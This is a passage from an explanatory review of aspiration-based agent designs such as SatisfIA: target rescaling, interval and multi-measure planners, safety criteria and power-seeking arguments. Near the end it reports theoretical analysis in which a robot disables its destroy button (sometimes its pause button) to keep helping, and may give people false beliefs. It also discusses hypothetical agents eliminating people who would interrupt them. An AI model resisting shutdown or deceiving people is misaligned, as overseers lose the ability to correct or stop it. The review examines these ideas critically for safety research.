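where n is the number of targets. The error was small only when ρ was small, while μ had no consistent effect.

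This is the opposite of what the counterexample suggests. The error depends only on average returns, and rescaling guarantees the right average while hard updates don't. But that guarantee assumes accurate values, which these agents didn't have. The environments also suited hard updates, because an agent that had collected too much could still lower its return by choosing bad arms for the remaining rounds, or by sailing against the arrows and losing a point per move. In the counterexample, the surplus arrives too late to correct.

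### Why a target needs accurate values

Dumas explains that an agent with a target needs accurate value estimates, while a maximizer only needs to rank the actions correctly. If the best action has the highest estimate in every state, the maximizer's policy is optimal even if all of the estimates are wrong.

For example, suppose two actions are worth 4 and 8 and the target is 5. The agent should take the better action a quarter of the time. Now suppose the estimated values are only half the true ones, 2 and 4. A maximizer still picks the better action and loses nothing. The agent with the target estimates that it can get at most 4, so it takes the better action every time, like a maximizer, and gets 8.

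The blog post compares what the methods need:

| Method | What it learns | What it needs in order to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Values of the best policy | The best action ranked first |
| Hard updates | Values of its own policy | Accurate values, or a chance to make up for overshooting |
| Aspiration rescaling | Values of its own policy and the two bounds | Accurate values for all three |

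The best evidence for this explanation comes from the agents with separately trained bounds. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in boat racing, the two bounding agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low, and rescaling did worse than hard updates. When Dumas trained them for 1 million steps, the results with hard updates stayed the same, and rescaling improved only enough to match that simpler method. Since the bounding policies had stopped changing, better value estimates are the likely reason for the improvement.

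In the empty grid, the agents with separately trained bounds performed poorly. Dumas suspected that the two bounding agents had seen different parts of the room. The lower one had mostly learned to linger in the top-left corner, while the upper one headed for the exit. An agent that combines them needs both estimates wherever it goes, including places that one of the two has hardly visited. Dumas suggested training both bounds further on the states that the combined agent visits, but had tested neither the explanation nor the remedy. DQN's general instability in this environment may also have hurt performance.

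None of the experiments tested whether aiming lower makes an agent safer. They measured only how close its average return came to the target.

Later work on target-conditioned agents also defines success in terms of action values. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) measures the gap between the requested return and the value of the chosen action, and separates this gap from random variation in a single episode's return. Its definition of an action's value counts only continuations in the region where value estimates are reliable. It also treats a target as feasible only if the value of a single action matches it or comes arbitrarily close. With actions worth 0, 4 and 10, a target of 7 would be infeasible, whereas Dumas's agent would reach it on average by choosing between the actions worth 4 and 10 with equal probability.

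### From learning to planning

*SatisfIA*, the project's November 2023 call for participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, still proposed to study mostly variants of reinforcement learning. But Heitzig soon switched to planning. According to *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the reasons included the problems with learning, discussions with other researchers and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Heitzig adapted existing algorithms for optimal planning to aspirations, which "worked much better". The first posts about the new approach appeared in spring 2024.

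The team also had a reason of principle. They assume that people should write a safe agent's decision rule by hand, rather than let it emerge from training, so that its properties can be known in advance. Dumas's last design already does this in part, because the agent learns only the bounds and a fixed rule makes the decisions.

SatisfIA's project page still lists reinforcement learning alongside planning, and several team members work on deep reinforcement learning. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the values of the reference policies with a method called expected SARSA. It resembles Q-learning, but moves each estimate toward the reward plus the next state's average value under a given policy, rather than its highest value. They write that preliminary experiments with a single evaluation measure suggest this is viable, but give no figures. Some of their proposed safety criteria would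 also require the agent to learn the transition probabilities. Learning each reference policy's values separately avoids the circularity of Dumas's first rescaling agents, but those values would still have to be accurate.

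## Target ranges and several measures at once

A household that asks for 2.5 apples on average would hardly mind getting 2.4, but the single-value planner counts 2.4 as a failure. Under SatisfIA's approach, people would state goals as desirable ranges, often for several variables at once. The planner therefore needs two extensions, one to handle intervals and one to handle several measures.

Heitzig's group also argues for ranges on safety grounds. Only rather special policies have an expected return of exactly 2.5, and the group worries that special policies could be dangerous. Geometrically, the policies that hit an exact value form a slice with no thickness through the space of all policies, and using a range gives that slice some thickness.

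### From a number to an interval

The agent's aspiration in state s is now an interval E(s). In each state, the agent does the following:

1. It gives every action an interval E(s, a) within that action's feasibility interval. E(s, a) is as close to E(s) as possible and equally wide. If the action's feasibility interval is narrower than E(s), the agent uses all of it.
2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose interval has its midpoint at or below the midpoint of E(s), and an over-achieving action, whose midpoint is at or above it.
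3. It randomizes between the two so that their midpoints average to the midpoint of E(s).
4. It observes the next state and rescales both ends of the chosen action's interval. Each end keeps its relative position between the lowest and highest feasible values.

In the shopping task, suppose the household wants between 2 and 3 apples on average. Walking has a feasibility interval from 3 to 6, so its aspiration runs from 3 to 4. Staying at home can only have an aspiration of 0. The midpoints of these aspirations are 3.5 and 0, and the midpoint of the household's range is 2.5, so the robot walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. If it averages between 3 and 4 apples when it walks, its overall average is between 2.14 and 2.86, which is within the range.

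This would fail if an action's interval could be wider than the state's. Suppose walking kept its whole interval from 3 to 6. The midpoint would be 4.5, the robot would walk with probability 5/9, and its overall average could be anywhere from 1.67 to 3.33. If neither candidate's interval is wider than E(s), their mixture isn't wider either, and since it has the same midpoint as E(s), it fits inside.

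The interval guarantee follows by the same backward argument as before. If the world model is correct and the initial interval lies within the starting state's feasibility interval, the expected return lies within the initial interval.

These four steps always produce an expected return exactly at the midpoint, because the proof for single values applies to the midpoints. The range changes how the robot gets there. With an exact target of 2.5, the aspiration for walking was 3, the bottom of its feasibility interval, so the robot could buy only one pack. With the range, the robot aims for 3 to 4 apples at the market and buys a second pack one time in six. Where the feasibility intervals leave room, a wider range keeps the agent further from their ends, which only extreme policies can reach.

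To use the leeway in the average itself, the agent has to give up the rule about midpoints. The robot's average would stay between 2 and 3 if it walked with any probability between 2/3 and 3/4. The planner for several measures uses this kind of leeway.

### "At least" as a special case

When the upper end of the initial interval is the highest attainable return, the goal becomes "at least c". The midpoint rule then sets the target halfway between c and the maximum, so a robot that should bring at least 2 apples and can bring at most 6 will bring 4 on average. But the interval still permits maximizing, because its upper end starts at the top of the feasibility interval and rescaling keeps it there.

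Dima and colleagues use a different rule in step 4, under which this can change. Their agent rescales only the midpoint, places an interval of the old width around the new midpoint, and shrinks this interval if it extends beyond the new feasibility interval.

Suppose a robot has to bring at least 4 apples on average, and is equally likely to reach a market with 10 apples or a stall with 2. The feasibility interval for this trip runs from 0 to 6, and the aspiration from 4 to 6. The aspiration's midpoint, 5, is five sixths of the way up the feasibility interval. At the market, the same fraction gives a midpoint of 8.33 and the aspiration runs from 7.33 to 9.33, so buying all 10 apples is too much. (Rescaling both ends would have given 6.67 to 10.) At the stall, the midpoint is 1.67 and the aspiration shrinks to between 1.33 and 2. An agent that starts out as a satisficer can thus end up having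 to avoid the maximum when it reaches a state with a wider feasibility interval than that of the action that led there.

### Several measures and a few reference policies

With d measures, each step adds a vector, such as apples bought and euros spent, to the total. The goal is an aspiration set, a region that should contain the vector of expected totals. The region has to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Separate ranges for apples and euros form a rectangle, which is convex. "Either no apples or at least ten" is not convex, because an agent that chose between 0 and 10 at random would average 5, which is outside the set.

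The attainable vectors also form a convex region, which can have many corners, but an agent doesn't need them all. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) proved that a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can produce any attainable vector of expected results, as long as every policy has finite expected results. The agent randomly picks one of these policies at the start and keeps to it. In their example, a commuter facing a train strike wants a better than 90% chance of getting to work within 40 minutes and an average journey of less than 27 minutes. No deterministic policy achieves both goals, but a mixture of two does: always waiting for the train, and trying the train twice before taking the bicycle.

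Dima and colleagues choose d + 1 reference policies before the episode starts. The expected vectors of these policies are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for one measure, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each state and each action has its own reference simplex. An action's corners are the expected vectors from taking that action and then following each reference policy. These simplices replace the feasibility intervals. They usually cover only part of what is attainable, so the agent gives up some targets but has only d + 1 corners to track.

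The agent uses a tracing map to carry a target from an action to the next state. Any point in a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions) is a weighted average of its corners. The agent finds the target's weights in the action's simplex and applies them to the corresponding corners of the next state's simplex. If we trace a point to every possible next state, add the step's rewards to each result and average by probability, we recover the original point, because this is true of each corner.

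Tracing an entire set is harder. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, an early sketch of the planner, stretches the set linearly along with the simplex. With two or more measures, this can skew the set differently in each next state, and the average of the skewed sets can extend outside the original set. Dima and colleagues trace only the center and place an unstretched copy of the set around it, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit. Because the copies have the same shape, their average also has that shape and stays inside the original set.

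### Choosing an action

In a state with aspiration set E and center x, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one action freely, perhaps by a safety criterion. For each corner of the state's simplex, it also picks an action whose own simplex touches the line from x to that corner. The reference policy for that corner always supplies one.
2. It gives each of these candidates an aspiration set. It moves a copy of E toward the corner in question, or toward the middle of the action's simplex for the free choice, until the copy fits into the action's simplex. If a full-sized copy doesn't fit anywhere along the way, it uses the largest one that does.
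3. It looks for probabilities that make the weighted average of the candidates' sets lie within E. Among these, it chooses the ones that make the free choice as likely as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with linear constraints.
4. It draws an action, observes the next state, and carries over the action's aspiration set as described above.

Step 3 always has a solution. The corners surround x, so the moves toward them can cancel out.

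An alternative is to clip the sets, cutting off the parts that stick out instead of shrinking the whole set. Clipping keeps the sets larger but can add up to d + 1 new faces at every step. Dima and colleagues expect it to be slower.

### Apples and euros over two days

Suppose a robot shops on two days. Each day it can buy nothing, a bag of six ordinary apples for €3 or a bag of three organic apples for €6. The household wants between 5 and 7 apples in total and wants to spend between €5 and €7, so that it gets some organic fruit without paying for too much of it. Both ranges apply to averages over many two-day trips. No fixed pair of purchases meets both ranges. For example, buying only one ordinary bag costs too little, and buying one bag of each kind gives nine apples for €9.

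Each of the three reference policies makes the same purchase on both days. Their results, in apples and euros, are (0, 0), (12, 6) and (6, 12). In this small task, the triangle with these corners happens to cover every attainable result. The aspiration set is a square centered at (6, 6).

On the first day, buying nothing has the reference triangle (0, 0), (6, 3), (3, 6), because that is what the robot can still get on the second day. The triangle for the ordinary apples is the same one moved by (6, 3), and for the organic apples it is moved by (3, 6). None of them contains the point (6, 6), so the robot has to move its aspiration set for every action. If the free choice is to buy nothing, the linear program gives these probabilities:

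| First purchase | Apples in total | Euros in total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 3/8 |
| Ordinary | 8 to 10 | 5 to 7 | 5/16 |
| Organic | 5 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 5/16 |

The lower limits for apples average to 3/8 × 2.5 + 5/16 × 8 + 5/16 × 5 = 5, as they should, and the other limits work out the same way.

Suppose the robot buys ordinary apples. It still needs between 2 and 4 apples and has between €2 and €4 to spend. An exact target of three apples for €3, the middle of both ranges, would force it to choose each of the three purchases with probability 1/3. With the ranges, it can favor ordinary apples again, buying them with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. This averages four apples for €2, which is just within both ranges.

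The first day had no such slack because all three sets were as large as the original. The designer can create slack by making the robot shrink the sets. With sets half as wide, buying nothing can have a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.375, but the robot then has a smaller set, and so less freedom, on the second day. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that spreads the loss evenly over the episode. Here it would halve the area on the first day and reduce the set to a point on the second.

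### What is proved and what is conjectured

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals always end up in the aspiration set, given a correct model and an initial set that fits into the reference simplex. They also proved that when the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴ · |A| · L at most, where d is the number of measures, |A| is the number of actions, and L depends on the numerical precision. Doubling the number of measures multiplies this limit by 16.

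For other shapes, the limit also grows with the number of corners and faces. This matters for the project's intended kind of goal, because d separate ranges form a box with 2^d corners, or 1,024 corners for ten ranges. A designer could use a simplex inside the box instead, but that would exclude some acceptable results.

There is no such proof for finding the reference policies. The search starts with a point x in the aspiration set and a random direction. It builds a policy whose results lie roughly in that direction from x, then checks whether the results of the policies found so far surround x. If they don't, it aims the next policy at the side that is still open.

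Dima and colleagues tested this search on random trees with 10 time steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures d from 1 to 8, and the average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if the policies' results lay in uniformly random directions around x. They conjecture that the number also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved environments. But the test used an easy target of 5 for every measure, which was in the middle of the possible range because each measure grew by a random amount between 0 and 1 per step. If the target were near the edge of what is attainable, most policies' results would lie on one side of x, and the search could take longer.

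They also published a recording of a run in a five-by-five grid with two measures. The aspiration set shrinks smoothly over the 10 steps to a point inside the initial set.

### Limits on the chances of events

An aspiration set can also limit the probabilities of events. For each event, the designer defines a measure whose total is 1 if the event occurs by the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the event's probability. For example, a delivery robot might need at least a 0.9 probability of arriving on time and at most a 0.01 probability of breaking something. The aspiration set is then the rectangle [0.9, 1] × [0, 0.01]. The events can overlap or depend on each other, as long as the combination is feasible.

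Guarantees in expectation are more satisfying for such goals than for apples, because the probability of a single event determines its whole distribution.

### Learning to reach a convex set

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* solves a similar problem without a world model. Sobhan Miryoosefi and colleagues describe their algorithm, ApproPO, as a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player picks a direction in which the results so far miss the target set. The other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that is rewarded for moving the results in the opposite direction. For instance, if the policies so far use too much of a resource, the next reward penalizes using it. After T rounds, the agent has T policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode.

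The expected results may end up further from the target set than necessary, but for a target set shaped like a cone the excess is at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

B is the largest size the measurement vector can have in one step, ε₀ is how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, and ε₁ is the error in estimating a policy's results. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 100/√T, so it falls to 1 after 10,000 rounds. Other bounded convex sets have a similar limit with larger constants.

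In practice, the algorithm can be much faster, partly because it reuses earlier policies. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it on a small grid where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The rover had to keep its discounted probability of a crash at most 0.2 and its return at least −0.17. ApproPO met both conditions after about 8,000 samples, roughly as fast as RCPO, an earlier method that handles only upper and lower limits. ApproPO could also make the rover spread its visits over part of the grid, which RCPO cannot do.

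Dima and colleagues note that ApproPO may need on the order of 1/ε² training passes for an error of ε, while their own method might need only about d. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure is a proven worst case and the second is a conjecture based on averages on small trees with a known model.

Unlike ApproPO, the SatisfIA planner keeps randomizing during an episode. In the two-day example, drawing one of the three reference policies at the start gives six apples for €6 on average, but the number of apples has a standard deviation of 4.9. Choosing day by day, and aiming for the middle of the remaining range on the second day, reduces the standard deviation to 3.3. ApproPO's policies are not necessarily maximizers, because the version in the experiments stops training a policy as soon as its reward passes a threshold.

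Later work relaxes some of ApproPO's requirements. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on algorithms that explore an environment before anyone has specified a reward, so the agent can plan for each new direction without exploring again. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) develops a planning method for designers who have a model of the environment. The method accepts any convex constraint on how often the agent takes each action in each state, such as a requirement to stay close to a demonstrator's frequencies.

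*An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) describes an agent that learns in a single endless run instead of in episodes. The agent tries to steer the long-run average of its rewards into a convex set, even if an adversary interferes. The idea comes from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on repeated games. The agent finds the point in the set nearest to its current average and rewards itself for moving in that direction. The paper proves that the eventual distance from the set is at most the sum of several errors, including those from imperfect learning and from policies too simple for the task.

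The researchers tested the agent on a simulated room with adversarial weather and occupancy. The average temperature violation had to stay within 0.5 degrees, the humidity violation within 0.03 and the energy cost within €0.20 an hour. After 180 simulated days, the agent averaged 0.524 degrees, 0.029 and €0.207, so it narrowly exceeded the temperature and cost limits. Its mean distance from the target set was 0.064, compared with 0.116 for a learner with fixed equal weights and 0.209 for an older method that trains 15 learners in parallel. A simple thermostat came last at 3.208, although it kept the temperature almost perfectly and cost the least. Nearly all of its distance came from humidity, which the researchers multiplied by 20. When a target set covers several measures, the distance from it always depends on how each measure is scaled.

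The agent could also change targets without retuning. On day 120, the researchers tightened the limits on temperature and humidity and allowed a higher cost. The agent moved toward the new target set but leveled off before reaching it.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) applies target sets to language models trained on human feedback, with a separate reward for each objective. Its analysis also covers sets that no policy can reach, where the aim is to get close. Developers do not usually train such models this way, however. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that mainstream alignment methods are not built on Blackwell's theorem, and lists non-convex target sets and guarantees for learned value functions among the open problems.

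## Using the leftover freedom for safety

The planning algorithms leave open how the agent picks its candidate actions, because every permitted choice yields the right expected return. The case that such an agent can be safer than a maximizer depends on how it uses this freedom. As SatisfIA presents it, the argument has four premises:

1. Many policies meet an aspiration, while very few maximize.
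2. Some of the policies that meet it are safer than what a maximizer would do.
3. Generic criteria can identify the safer ones without a detailed account of human values.
4. The agent can choose by these criteria without turning back into a maximizer.

The project tries out its criteria on a small task that shows how much freedom a target can leave an agent. The agent has seven days to collect 14 apples. Each day it can gather up to six apples or eat up to six, and its stock may drop below zero. Only one schedule yields the maximum of 42 apples, while 965,644 schedules yield exactly 14.

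The second premise is plausible for everyday tasks, though some targets are so demanding that every policy that meets them does damage. The third is a working hypothesis of the project. The researchers expect a few abstract properties to matter for safety in almost any task, such as how much an agent changes its environment, how novel its behavior is, and how drastically it could alter the world. The fourth depends on how the agent applies the criteria.

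### Two simple criteria that fail

The criteria that take the least computation use only numbers that the agent already has at the current step. One of them penalizes extreme aspirations. If λ is the relative position of an action's aspiration in that action's feasibility interval, the penalty is 4(λ − 1/2)², which is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. An agent that stays near the middle should never need an extreme policy.

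In the apple task, this agent gathers as much as it can on the first day. After it takes *a* apples, the feasible totals for the week run from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, with *a* in the middle. The middle is closest to the target of 14 when *a* is 6. On the second day the agent needs 8 more and takes 6 again, for the same reason. On the third day it takes the last 2, and then it rests.

Another criterion penalizes extreme steps. It applies the same formula to the day's harvest, which can be between −6 and 6. The middle of that range is zero, so the agent does nothing as long as it can still reach the target later. It waits for four days, takes 2 apples on the fifth to keep the target reachable, and then has to take 6 on each of the last two days.

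Both agents get exactly 14 apples, and both spend two days at the limit, although two apples a day would have been enough. Adding the penalties together doesn't clearly help, because the result depends on the units. The researchers added up the squared distances in apples, and found that the agent still takes six on the first day. With the two penalties as defined above, each between 0 and 1, the agent would instead put off most of the work:

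| What the agent minimizes | Apples gathered on each day |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspirations | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum, with distances in apples | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more at some point |
| Sum, with each penalty between 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

The researchers think these criteria fall short because they account for only the next step, not what the agent will have to do later.

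### Criteria that look ahead

Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria that cover the rest of the episode. The agent can calculate them backward from the final states, much as it calculates values.

One way to use the leftover freedom is to choose a policy whose return has low variance. Low variance means that the agent does its task reliably, which is usually what the user wants, but it is a questionable guide to safety. People who might interrupt the agent are a source of variance, so penalizing variance gives the agent a reason to prevent interruptions.

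The disordering potential is meant as a safety criterion. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned in the worst way. Formally, it is the highest entropy of the future course of events that any policy could produce, where entropy is a standard measure of unpredictability. In bits, the recursion is

H(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ −log₂ p(s′ | s, a) + H(s′) ],

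H(s) = log₂ Σ 2^H(s, a),

where the second sum runs over the actions, and H is 0 in the final states. Suppose a robot can do its job either in a storeroom with two switches or in a control room with eight. It can press one switch, and each switch ends the episode in a different state. The disordering potential is log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the storeroom and log₂ 8 = 3 bits in the control room. In the corridor outside, it is log₂(2 + 8), or about 3.3 bits. If both rooms allow the robot to meet its aspiration, the criterion favors the storeroom.

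The measure counts possible futures regardless of what happens in them. For example, the eight switches might select radio stations, while one of the two switches in the storeroom floods the building. The recursion also counts a choice between two actions with identical results as one bit of disorder, so the score depends on how the designer lists the actions.

A third criterion is the distance from a default policy, which the agent might learn by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single choice, this is the average of log₂(p/p₀), where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the agent and the default policy give to the action the agent takes. If shoppers buy one pack of apples 90% of the time and two packs 10% of the time, a robot that always buys one pack has a divergence of 0.15 bits, and a robot that always buys two has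 a divergence of 3.3 bits. An action that nobody takes has an infinite penalty. Because this criterion draws on human behavior, it is less generic than the others but carries more information about what people consider normal.

The SatisfIA project's *webppl-agents-satisfia*, a software library for planning, includes versions of all three. It also has a penalty on the agent's power, measured as the squared width of the interval of feasible totals. In the earlier shopping task, this measure would be 9 at the market, where the robot can still get between 3 and 6 apples, and 0 once it has decided to stay at home. An ability that doesn't affect the number of apples, such as locking people out of the market afterward, adds nothing to the measure. Counting every state the agent could reach would cover more of its power, but quickly becomes impractical.

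These criteria do not fix the problem in the apple example that led the researchers to look further ahead. Every fixed schedule that ends with 14 apples has zero variance, and the disordering potential and the width of the feasible interval depend only on how many days are left. The criteria therefore give the agent no reason to prefer two apples a day to 6, 6 and 2, unless its default policy comes from someone who gathers evenly. Uneven apple picking is harmless, and the criteria target other dangers, but the example suggests that a designer needs to know what kind of extreme behavior to expect before choosing a criterion.

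### Choosing by a score without maximizing it

Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the lowest penalty. Their agent draws its candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β · L), where L is the action's penalty. The agent ignores the penalty when β is 0 and almost always takes the lowest-penalty action when β is very large. Setting β to η/(Lmax − Lmin) makes the lowest-penalty action e^η times as likely as the highest-penalty one, or about ten times as likely for η = 2.3.

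With several criteria, the agent can apply them one after another as filters. For example, it might keep only the actions whose first penalty lies in the lowest tenth of the range, narrow these down by a second criterion, and make a weighted random choice by the last. Another option is to combine the penalties into one number while limiting how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. The project borrows a formula from economics for this:

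L = 1 − [ Σ bᵢ · (1 − Lᵢ)^ρ ]^(1/ρ).

The penalties Lᵢ lie between 0 and 1, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1. With ρ = 1, the combined penalty is a weighted average. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the combined penalty approaches the largest individual penalty. Suppose one action has penalties of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0 and 0.9. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the second action looks better, at 0.45 compared with 0.5. With ρ = −1, the second action's combined penalty rises to 0.82 while the first's stays at 0.5, so the first action looks better.

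A combined safety score is still an objective function, and its designer may have overlooked an important danger. An agent that minimizes the score may then exploit the omission, just as a maximizer exploits a flawed reward. The SatisfIA researchers raise this objection, which is why they randomize the agent's choice of action. An agent that doesn't fully minimize the score is less likely to choose an action for which the score is badly wrong.

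The drawback of this remedy is that the agent will sometimes take actions that the score correctly marks as dangerous. If an agent has one safe action and a hundred dangerous ones, and the safe action is ten times as likely as each dangerous one, it will take a dangerous action 91% of the time. Filtering would prevent this if its criterion recognized the danger. Small risks also add up over an episode. A 1% chance of a damaging action at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one. The researchers suggest ways to set β but no way to calculate the best balance between the two risks.

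### When unsafe policies are common

Dima and colleagues suggest that randomness itself could be a safety measure, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They compare this to quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best few percent of a base distribution of actions.

This may be true of a random action, but it is less convincing for a random choice among plans that accomplish something. In the apple task, 43% of all schedules include at least one day with the maximum harvest of six, compared with 73% of the schedules that yield 14 apples. If a six-apple day were dangerous, selecting for success would make the danger more common, and a random choice among successful schedules would usually be unsafe.

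Heitzig accepts the general point. In replies to readers, Heitzig wrote that unsafe ways of meeting a goal might be too common for a uniformly random choice to avoid, and gave this as the reason for using explicit safety criteria. The argument for SatisfIA's agents therefore requires safety criteria that work, not just a large number of suitable policies.

### Modest goals that conflict with people

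One of those readers objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still expect people to stop it, and might get rid of them to make sure it gets its paperclips.

Having the agent aim for its target only in expectation weakens this incentive somewhat. If there is a 30% chance that someone will switch the agent off, it can plan to make more paperclips in the cases where it stays on, as the shopping robot does when public transport is unreliable. But this works only while the target remains feasible despite the interruptions, and a penalty on variance would undo the effect.

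Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and did not claim that the decision rule solves it. In Heitzig's view, an agent's goals come from the tasks people give it, so a system should reject a task that would interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan. Heitzig expects that such a jury would reject almost every instruction to maximize something, leaving aspirations as the main kind of goal. On this view, aspirations may be necessary for a safe system, but most of the protection against conflict has to come from refusing tasks, which the planning algorithms do not do.

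### Power-seeking without maximizing

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that giving up maximization does little to prevent agents from seeking power. He and colleagues had already proved that, in certain environments, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to decision rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. These include satisficers, which choose at random among the options whose expected utility is above a threshold. Turner also includes agents that grade plans by how close each plan's expected utility is to a set level.

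The argument relies on counting. Suppose an agent can bring about eleven outcomes, one that requires it to shut down now and ten that require it to keep running. Exactly one outcome has the value that the agent aims for. If we shuffle the values among the outcomes in every possible way, the desired value falls on an outcome that requires the agent to keep running in 10/11 of the arrangements. This is true whether that value is the highest of the eleven or the fifth highest.

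Heitzig replied that the general claim seemed to lack a formal proof, and that the counting argument seemed to assume an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. SatisfIA's agents use safety criteria, so Heitzig did not see how the argument applied to them. The 2022 paper does contain a theorem for rules that depend only on expected utility, and such rules need not choose uniformly. Heitzig's conclusion still holds for agents with secondary criteria, such as disordering potential or distance from a default policy, because the theorem does not cover rules that use more than expected utilities. Turner's own list of ways around the result includes decision rules with a built-in bias toward harmless behavior, such as imitating people. An agent outside the theorem's scope can still be unsafe, because a poorly chosen criterion could make power more attractive.

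Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act with shuffled values is weak evidence about its behavior. Thorstad focuses on the original theorem for optimal policies and imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

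Dreamland is also a problem for SatisfIA. If it had 1,000 states, all connected to one another, an agent inside it could produce about 10 bits of disorder per step. An agent guided by disordering potential would therefore avoid Dreamland, even though it is one of the most harmless places the agent could go.

### What the simulations tested

The simulations that Dima and colleagues report tested aspiration propagation and the search for reference policies, but not whether any safety criterion reduces harm. The software library implements the criteria, but its description gives no results. SatisfIA's project page lists simulations in AI safety gridworlds, small test environments for unsafe behavior, as part of its research, but also gives no results. The apple task is still the clearest worked demonstration of the criteria, and the simple ones failed in it.

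A useful test would compare three agents with the same flawed measure: a maximizer, an agent that meets an aspiration by choosing candidate actions arbitrarily, and an agent that meets it by choosing them with a safety criterion. Comparing the last two would show how much of any improvement comes from the criterion.

### From the agent's power to people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) makes a measure of human power the agent's main objective. It describes a robot that tries to increase the power of the people around it without knowing or guessing what they currently want.

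The robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates the probability that the person would attain each one. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2 to get the person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably attain any of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of attaining each has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, because squaring favors reliable choices. When the robot combines the power of several people, it gives extra weight to those who have little. With the parameters in the paper, no gain for one other person can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options.

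This departs from the original project, which worked from the hypothesis that an agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world. The robot maximizes only "softly", meaning that actions with better long-term scores are more likely but never certain. The reason is the same as for the random choice among safety scores. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) explains that the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those to undesirable levels. But too little maximization leads the robot to take actions that the measure correctly scores as disempowering.

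The 2025 paper tests the objective with learning agents in a small gridworld, where a locked door separates a person from a goal that the robot does not know. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and learned by tabular Q-learning. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior in a very simple setting, but the experiment had only one person and gave the robot no opportunity to gain from harmful behavior.

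According to the researchers' analysis, the robot could give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It could also gain more power than the people it assists, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. The 2026 paper analyzes a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because if it were destroyed, people would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or considers its help too valuable.

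Heitzig and Potham do not regard such behavior as clearly undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. That defense depends on the measure being right. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness would disable the button when people most need it.

Heitzig and Potham also mention a use of the measure that is closer to the aspiration-based approach. A robot could pursue some other goal under the constraint that human power must not fall below its initial level. They point out that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and they analyze only the version with soft maximization. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. It leaves larger tests to a follow-up and calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

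## Maximizing the probability of reaching a threshold

SatisfIA's planners control the average return, whereas an agent using the threshold-probability criterion maximizes P(G ≥ c), the probability that the return G of a single episode is at least c. This criterion suits tasks in which a near miss is as bad as a complete failure. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) gives the example of driving to the airport, where the average travel time matters less than the chance of catching the plane.

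To plan for this criterion, the agent needs to know its remaining target x as well as the state s. Let W(s, x) be the highest probability, over all policies, of collecting at least x from s onward. Then

W(s, x) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · W(s′, x − r),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r. At the end of the episode, W is 1 if x is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. The agent works backward from there. With a discount factor γ, the new remaining target is (x − r)/γ instead of x − r, as in Dumas's hard update.

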